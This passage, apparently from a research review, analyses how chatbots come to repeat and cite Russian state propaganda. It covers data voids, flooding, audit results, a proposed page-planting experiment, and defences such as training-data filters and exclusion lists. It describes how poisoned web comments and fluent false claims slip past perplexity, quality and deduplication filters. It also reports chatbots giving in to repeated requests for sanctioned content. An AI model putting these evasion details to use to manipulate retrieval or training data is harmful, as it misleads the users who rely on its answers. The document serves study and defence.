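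A much larger study, by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, fits neither explanation well. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what missing coverage would produce. There was also little sign of flooding, since these sources did not become more common as the election approached and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. The team mainly blames how the assistants choose sources.

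Other studies also suggest that the language of the question matters. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems favour a country's state-controlled outlets when users ask in that country's language. In tests for Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* in September 2026, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. ISD found that language made little difference, but it asked no questions in Russian.

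Missing coverage may still play a part within a language. A topic can have plenty of reliable articles in Latvian and English but few in Russian, a language in which state media publish a lot. The number of speakers alone doesn't explain the results, because Latvian has the fewest speakers of the three languages but had the best result. Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. These findings are compatible with the Latvian result if the subject matters as well as the language, since Latvian newspapers cover a Latvian election thoroughly but hardly anyone reports on Ukraine in Gaelic.

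### Questions chosen from data voids

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) took the opposite approach in October 2026 and asked only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

Claude and Mistral repeated claims at nearly equal rates, but Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in only 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of these answers and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, which is probably a better guide to how often a reader would be misled.

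GDI's main example is the question of whether Russia had captured Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. In one answer, Mistral said yes without caveat. Claude reported that the Russian defence ministry had announced the capture, but said it could find no independent confirmation. Claude's answer still counts as repeating the claim, though it is close to what a careful journalist would write. GDI asked Mistral this question eight times, and the answers ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

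GDI says the capture of Volnoye never happened, and that this is why mainstream outlets did not report it. But missing coverage is weak evidence that a claim is false. A village near the front can change hands before any independent reporter confirms it, so a true claim can also lack coverage at first. GDI's category of "contested or false" claims allows for this, but it also means the 70% may include claims that nobody has disproved.

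The selection also means that the audit can't distinguish between the two explanations. Every question was about a topic that Kremlin-aligned sites actively promoted and no reliable pages covered. The audit had no matching questions on well-covered topics, so it can't show how much the void raised the rate. It also can't show whether the number of pages mattered, because it didn't compare topics that those sites had promoted to different degrees.

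GDI also has an interest in the remedy it proposes, which is to give chatbots a list of sites to exclude from their searches, because it has supplied such lists to advertising companies. To its credit, it published a test with a disappointing result. When Claude's searches excluded a list of 191 sites, those sites appeared in only one of 34 matched answers, down from 30 without the list. Yet Claude's answers agreed with the false claims about as often either way, in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the false claims evidently did not depend on those sites alone.

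### How a campaign can use a gap

A campaign can manipulate a chatbot by filling information gaps, although the title of the study by Alyukov and colleagues attributes the Pravda links to "information gaps, not manipulation". Inventing a story creates a gap. For example, no newspaper had reported on the Danish instructor Jepp Hansen before Russian media announced his death, because he did not exist. Guerra and colleagues showed with invented topics that even one page can succeed in a gap like this. Removing the planted page would prevent the citation, and an accurate article might prevent it too, so both the planted page and the lack of an accurate article are causes.

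Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does. The network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that it would concentrate on obscure stories if it were trying to exploit voids.

This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a network that republishes everything will fill obscure gaps without anyone having to find them. Russian state media also provide a wide range of material to copy. In a comparison of English-language state media, Li and colleagues found that Russia's outlets cover international affairs broadly while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A Russian outlet is therefore more likely than a Ukrainian one to be the only English source on a minor event elsewhere, such as one in Armenia.

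A calculation shows how flooding and missing coverage can work together. If P propaganda pages and R reliable pages match a question, and a chatbot picks one of them at random, the chance that it picks propaganda is P/(P + R).

| Reliable pages | Chance with 1 propaganda page | Chance with 100 propaganda pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |

The other 99 propaganda pages make a large difference when a topic has five reliable pages, but add nothing when it has none. Flooding may therefore matter most on topics with a little reliable coverage. An audit that compares only famous stories with topics that have no reliable coverage would miss this.

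Real search engines rank pages by quality and often group copies together, so a hundred copies have much less effect than a hundred independent pages. Liu and colleagues, for instance, put 40 posts on their own website and got no citations within a week.

### NewsGuard's side

NewsGuard accepts much of the argument that missing coverage explains the citations. Four months before the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, wrote that chatbots usually do well on major events with extensive reporting. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. Problems arose on subjects with little credible coverage. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive Gordon Crovitz likewise argues that misinformation sites are often the only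 news sources AI models can reach.

The disagreement is over what fills the gaps and why. Sadeghi describes the Pravda network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt language models and argues that a claim becomes hard to keep out of chatbots' answers once dozens of sites have repeated it. Her best evidence is a May 2025 audit, which found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same kinds of claims and cited other Russian propaganda sites instead.

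The audit shows that chatbots can still repeat a claim after one group of sites is removed, as GDI's test with the exclusion list also suggests. It doesn't show that this takes a large number of pages. If no reliable outlet has covered a story, removing the Pravda sites leaves fewer pages, all making the same claim, and a chatbot may repeat it even if only two or three remain. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* promotes the company's own data as a safeguard for chatbots.

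The growth of the Pravda network offers a rough test of whether flooding explains the citations. In November 2025, Common Crawl held about a thousand times as many pages from the network's English site as it had a year earlier. If the number of pages were the deciding factor, links to the network should have become much more common. NewsGuard found links in 12% of answers in March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8% that April. ISD counted only two links in 300 answers in a study published that October.

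This apparent decline counts against the idea that more pages automatically bring more citations. But the three studies used different questions, and only the first two based many of theirs on Pravda stories. AI companies may also have blocked the network's sites after the publicity in March 2025. Counting links also can't show whether the extra pages will affect future models through training.

Early successes may also disappear once fact-checkers cover the stories. In November 2025, Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney asked ChatGPT and Copilot about the burned effigy and the supposed ban on Truth Social. She reported for UTS (2025) that both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers, so these were no longer data voids. However, neither chatbot had linked to a Pravda site on either question in April, so her test doesn't show that the new coverage changed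 their answers.

### A study that could decide

No published study appears to have measured coverage in advance and also varied the number of propaganda pages. An experiment could do both with harmless invented claims like those of Guerra and colleagues. Researchers might create 180 claims and randomly assign each one 1, 10 or 100 planted pages and 0, 1 or 5 accurate pages explaining that the claim is false. That gives nine combinations with 20 claims in each. The pages would have to be spread over similar websites, so that the effect of a website's quality isn't mistaken for the effect of the number of pages.

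For claims with P planted pages and R accurate ones, the results could then be fitted to

log-odds of a citation = a + b·ln P − c·ln(1 + R)

Here b measures how much extra planted pages help, and c measures how much accurate pages protect. If flooding is the main cause, b should be large and c small, but if missing coverage is, b should be close to zero and c large. The researchers should also check whether b changes with R, because extra pages may help only when they compete with other pages.

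The team would also need to ask every question with search switched on and off, to separate retrieved claims from guesses. Policy Genome already tests models in both modes. In two of three test rounds without web search, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus gave answers in Russian confirming that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but its answers in English and Romanian denied it. Retrieved pages can't have caused this difference, because search was off.

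A parallel study could follow real propaganda without planting any. Researchers would list new claims from the Pravda network each week and count the reliable articles and the network's copies in each language before questioning any chatbot. They would repeat the questions as more copies appeared and fact-checkers responded. If citations rose with the number of copies while reliable coverage stayed the same, that would support flooding. A drop in citations soon after the first fact-check, even as the network kept publishing, would support missing coverage.

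The main obstacle to the experiment is the number of pages. With an average of 37 planted pages per claim, 180 claims would add 6,660 pages of invented material to the web, and crawlers might save some before the researchers took them down. A closed collection like Shah and Ozgur's would avoid this, but it would leave out commercial search engines, and how those engines rank the copies is a large part of what the researchers need to measure.

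## Defences and the evidence for them

### Filling voids with reliable pages

If chatbots cite propaganda because no reliable source has covered a subject, as Alyukov and colleagues argue, then publishing reliable pages should help. Golebiewski and boyd proposed this for search engines years before chatbots began to search the web. The approach suits voids that people can predict. For example, a museum can publish an answer to "Did the Holocaust happen?", and a charity can keep its pages findable under old terms as well as new ones. Laboratory tests give the idea some support. Planted documents became less successful as researchers added accurate ones, though they didn't stop working.

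Nobody can do this for a newly invented term. The seller of Ulvexa made up the name, and there are about 309 million possible six-letter names (26⁶), so no doctor could have written a warning about it in advance. Reliable publishers can only respond afterwards, when the planted page may already have been in search results for days. A regulator could still help beforehand by publishing a complete list of approved supplements. A chatbot that checked the list could report that Ulvexa wasn't on it, even though no reliable page mentioned the name. This wouldn't work for breaking news, which has no equivalent list.

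Each new page takes time to write, and a correction can introduce people to a phrase they had never heard, as happened with "crisis actors". Adding pages also does little for topics that are already well covered. In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' study of Latvia's election, sources tied to hostile states appeared most often on well-documented topics.

### How TildeOpen's developers filtered their data

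Developers can also remove propaganda from the data before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

The developers looked at the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and then removed whole sites, using public blacklists and their own. The blacklists covered domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and applied to every language. The paper gives no figure for how much text this removed.

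The Russian text that remained still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the developers filtered it again by topic. They sorted the documents into 200 clusters using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

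The topic filter removes documents based on their subject, regardless of what they say about it. The developers defend this by citing Russian law, under which public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. Most Russian-language pages come from Russia, so the pages on these subjects mostly give the government's view. But the filter would also delete war reporting by The Insider, which publishes in Russian as well as English. The developers acknowledge that this strict filtering may weaken the model's understanding of Russian society, for example by removing forum discussions.

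The filter could therefore make a data void worse. A model trained on little Russian text about the war has to answer questions in Russian from what it learned in other languages. This may work well, since the developers kept text about the war in Ukrainian, Latvian and English. But if someone connects the model to a search engine, it will find the same Russian pages that the filter removed, and it will have learned less that contradicts them. In Kamińska and Klynina's small comparison, a Russian-oriented model rejected Russian disinformation most firmly, which is another reason not to assume that less Russian text means less propaganda.

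Tilde did not test whether the filtering changed the model's answers. The developers couldn't afford to train a second model without the filter, and they ran no tests for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also say that standard bias tests barely exist for most of the model's languages. That is true of general tests, but the Institute of the Estonian Language has tested models specifically on Russian narratives. Training two much smaller models, one with the filter and one without, and asking both the same questions would give at least a first estimate of the filter's effect.

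### Comments, page owners and old snapshots

Blacklists don't stop someone from planting text on another person's website. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web pages but did not test any of them.

Developers could separate comments from the main text and either delete them or filter them more strictly, so that a good article no longer helps a bad comment get through. Deleting every comment would close this route but also remove useful discussion, such as a reader's correction of a mistake in the article.

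Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Counts by Graf and colleagues imply that these pages make up only about 0.8% of the web, though the researchers call this a significant fraction. Developers would lose little text this way, but spammers could still create accounts on other sites.

The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag any new comments. This would help most when a comment appears on an article that nobody has discussed for years. It would help less on active pages, where new comments are normal, and it can't be used when the archive holds only one copy of a page.

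Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. Most pages with comment systems run on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach many sites.

Ordinary removal of duplicates did not help in the tests by Graf and colleagues. Their filter compared whole documents, so it did not count two different articles as duplicates when the same comment appeared under both. TildeOpen's developers compared paragraphs instead, and treated a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared. This should catch a comment pasted onto many pages, but probably not one that a language model has reworded each time. The developers also did not use this method on English text, because there was too much of it to process.

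### Gibberish and fluent claims

Filters that look for strange text should catch some backdoors but very little propaganda. A perplexity filter, for example, removes pages whose words a language model finds improbable. Suppose that ordinary text scores 20 and gibberish scores 50,000. Because perplexity is based on a geometric mean, a page on which gibberish makes up a share g of the tokens scores

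20^(1−g) × 50,000^g

A page that is half gibberish scores 1,000 and would be easy to spot. If a short gibberish comment makes up 5% of the page, the score is only about 30, which an unusual but genuine article might also reach. A fluent lie about a vaccine would barely change the score.

TildeOpen's rules have the same weakness. They remove documents with unusual amounts of punctuation, with very long words, or in which fewer than 8% of the words are common ones such as "the" and "of". A competently written propaganda article would pass all of these rules, although a page of random characters would probably break at least one.

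Quality classifiers don't check facts either. When Graf and colleagues planted the comment that gravity does not exist in Australia, the page scored almost 300 times the minimum for its topic. A toxicity filter, which detects hateful or obscene language, would be unlikely to remove that comment or one favouring Boeing over Airbus. It might catch the harmful answers used in some backdoor attacks, but Graf and colleagues tested neither toxicity nor perplexity filters.

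Rewriting pages before training has the same weakness, since it removed gibberish far more reliably than false claims. Post-training can weaken planted preferences and backdoors, but it works best against a backdoor when the developer knows or guesses which hidden behaviour to correct.

### Exclusion lists for web searches

At the retrieval stage, a company can stop its chatbot from reading known propaganda sites. GDI recommends a list of these sites that it would keep updating as investigators link more of them to hostile states. GDI calls this a partial solution, and in its own test on Claude, the list made no measurable difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims.

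Comparing the two models in the same audit also suggests that lists have a limited effect. Mistral never appeared to read TASS, RT or Sputnik, Russia's main state outlets, while Claude did. Yet Mistral repeated contested claims about as often as Claude and presented them as true more often. This is only a rough comparison because the models differ in many other ways, but avoiding the best-known outlets didn't stop Mistral from repeating contested claims. GDI also found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so judging a list by counting links would miss some of the pages Claude had used.

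Lists should work better if the aim is only to stop chatbots from citing state media. In the Latvian study, overt Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the hostile citations, and a fairly short list could cover them. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues repeated the test for Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources.

Copied text is much harder to exclude. A list of state outlets would miss most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found, because it was on other websites. New websites are also cheap to set up, as Storm-1516 has shown, and a list can include them only after somebody has identified them.

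A stricter approach is to let a chatbot read only approved sites. Ukrainian civil society groups already publish "white lists" of accurate news channels for readers, and government organisations list outlets tied to the Kremlin. DFRLab notes that Ukraine still faces large amounts of false content aimed at other countries. This is little evidence of whether white lists would work for chatbots, because the lists guide people in Ukraine, not the audiences that content targets. A white list would stop a chatbot from reading a hoax site created last week, but it might also exclude the only local newspaper that covers a village near the front.

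### Checking pages instead of websites

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a list of websites misses. In January 2024 they searched Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo for 20 narratives common in Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe. They wrote a loaded and a neutral query for each narrative and translated them into nine languages. Trained coders read a sample of the pages and decided whether each supported the narrative. Of the 2,183 pages in the final dataset, 388 (18%) supported it. The share ranged from 8% of pages in Hindi to 36% in Russian.

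The team then tested whether software could find those 388 pages. It combined four public lists of propaganda sites, trained several classifiers on the coders' decisions, and asked language models to judge the pages without any training examples. One of the classifiers, SetFit, is designed to learn from small sets of examples. The page counts in the table are approximate, calculated from the study's error rates.

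| Method | Supporting pages found | Supporting pages missed | Other pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of websites | 137 | 251 | 180 |
| SetFit | 170 | 220 | 110 |
| GPT-5-nano | 295 | 95 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 270 | 120 | 100 |

Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The lists had a precision of 43%, meaning that 43% of the pages they flagged supported a narrative, and a recall of 35%, meaning that they found 35% of the supporting pages. Their F1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.39. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.71 on English translations and 0.73 on the original pages.

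Two of the lists draw on collections published in 2017 and 2019, so a current list would include more of the newer sites. But 69% of the supporting pages the lists missed were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites, which a search company could hardly block. Even a list of every site in the dataset outside these categories would have covered at most about 55% of the supporting pages.

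One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had hurt Europe instead. The coders judged only that the article supports a narrative the Kremlin also promotes, not that the article is false or that *taz* is a propaganda outlet.

### Deciding what counts as propaganda

The *taz* commentary shows why deciding what counts as propaganda is partly political. Other narratives in the dataset include the claims that the United States seeks global dominance and that Western media censor important information. Many people believe these things for reasons unrelated to Russia. A company that used the dataset's labels to remove pages would also remove ordinary criticism of Western governments.

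Even trained coders with written instructions often disagreed. Tonneau and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Coders disagreed on 25% of pages about whether the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 5% of those about whether the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. When a third coder settled a dispute, they usually decided that the page did not support the narrative. The smaller language models made the same kind of mistake more often, treating pages that discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

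False alarms become a bigger problem when propaganda is rare. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that did not support a narrative. If only 200 of 10,000 pages on the same subjects supported one, it would find about 138 of them and wrongly flag about 540 others, so about four out of five flagged pages would be false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues suggest requiring a model to quote the passage that endorses the narrative before it flags a page, but they have not tested this.

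These problems are smaller for concrete false claims, such as the story that President Zelensky banned Truth Social, because people can check them. A company could correct such claims without taking a position on sanctions or American power, but it would have to find each one first.

### Lower rankings and warnings

A search system can also rank a doubtful site lower instead of excluding it. Suppose that a chatbot picks one page at random from P propaganda pages and R reliable ones, but each propaganda page counts for only a fraction w of a reliable page. The chance that it picks propaganda is then

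wP/(wP + R)

With one propaganda page and five reliable ones, setting w to 0.1 reduces the chance from 17% to 2%. With 100 propaganda pages and the same five reliable ones, it only falls from 95% to 67%. In a true data void, where there are no reliable pages, the chance stays at 100% however small w is, so ranking propaganda lower does not help.

In that situation, a chatbot can still tell the user how little it found. GDI recommends that answers make clear when no reputable news outlet has confirmed a claim, as Claude did when asked about the village of Volnoye. But chatbots don't give such warnings reliably. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, most answers that used a planted page had no warning, and asking sceptically helped only somewhat.

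Such a warning has to depend on the number of independent sources, not pages. Otherwise the Pravda network could avoid it by publishing the same article on 20 sites. Grouping pages with nearly identical text would catch copies, but stories that a campaign has rewritten or translated would be harder to group.

Labelling state media should be easier, because researchers already know who owns RT. Unlike exclusion, it would also preserve access for users with a good reason to read the Russian government's position. But the assistants in the Latvian study rarely identified state-affiliated sources as such, even though Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the answers as generally factual.

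Warnings also have a drawback. Many true facts about small places, rare diseases or local politics appear in only one source. If chatbots attached the same warning to all of them, users might learn to ignore it.

### EU sanctions and disclosure rules

In March 2022 the EU banned broadcasting or distributing content from several Russian state outlets. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July, in a case RT France had brought. According to Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024), hosting or broadcasting such content to audiences in the EU is illegal, including on social media.

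It is less clear how the ban applies to language models, which were not yet in wide public use when the EU adopted it. TildeOpen's developers believe they are legally required to remove sanctioned domains from training data. Their interpretation is debatable, since a model can learn from an article without passing it on to anyone. A chatbot that gives a user in Paris long excerpts from RT comes much closer to distributing its content.

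Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested six chatbots in June and August 2026 by asking for news from sanctioned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Mistral's chatbot and Gemini refused at first but complied after repeated requests, The Insider reports, and only Meta AI consistently refused.

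RSF argues that Meta AI's refusals prove that compliance is technically possible. That is true for requests that name a sanctioned outlet, which a company can recognise easily, but the refusals don't show that Meta AI could recognise an RT article on another website or a paraphrased RT claim. RSF has asked the European Commission to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its duty to prevent systemic disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and to start proceedings against the other companies. OpenAI replied that it would look more closely at the findings.

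The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. *TildeOpen LLM* describes Article 53 as requiring developers to respect copyright holders who opt out of text mining and to be open about their training data. A code of practice from July 2025 adds that developers should use legal sources and avoid known piracy sites. These rules don't address accuracy, only copyright and disclosure, so a developer could follow all of them and still train on a false story from a site that isn't under sanctions.

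Disclosure could still help researchers find out which corpora a model learned from and search them for planted text. How much it helps depends on how detailed the disclosure is. TildeOpen's developers name their main datasets and explain their filters, but an outsider can't tell from the paper how many Pravda articles the blacklists caught.

### What developers say they do

Companies say much less about their defences than Tilde does. After Demos published its audit of claims from a fake human rights group, Nilsson-Julien asked for comment from the five companies whose models had repeated the claims. Mistral said it was continually investing in advanced detection and prevention. OpenAI said it had teams working to disrupt covert influence operations and low-credibility sources. Google and xAI had not replied by publication. In the published replies, no company named a filter, gave a failure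 rate or said whether it removes propaganda sites from its training data.

A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that the company has a threat intelligence team that looks for foreign influence operations, and that it designed Claude to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. Presenting a range of perspectives is sensible for political disagreements, but it can make an invented event look like a genuine dispute. For example, chatbots in the study by Alyukov and colleagues presented a Pravda site as one side of the story.
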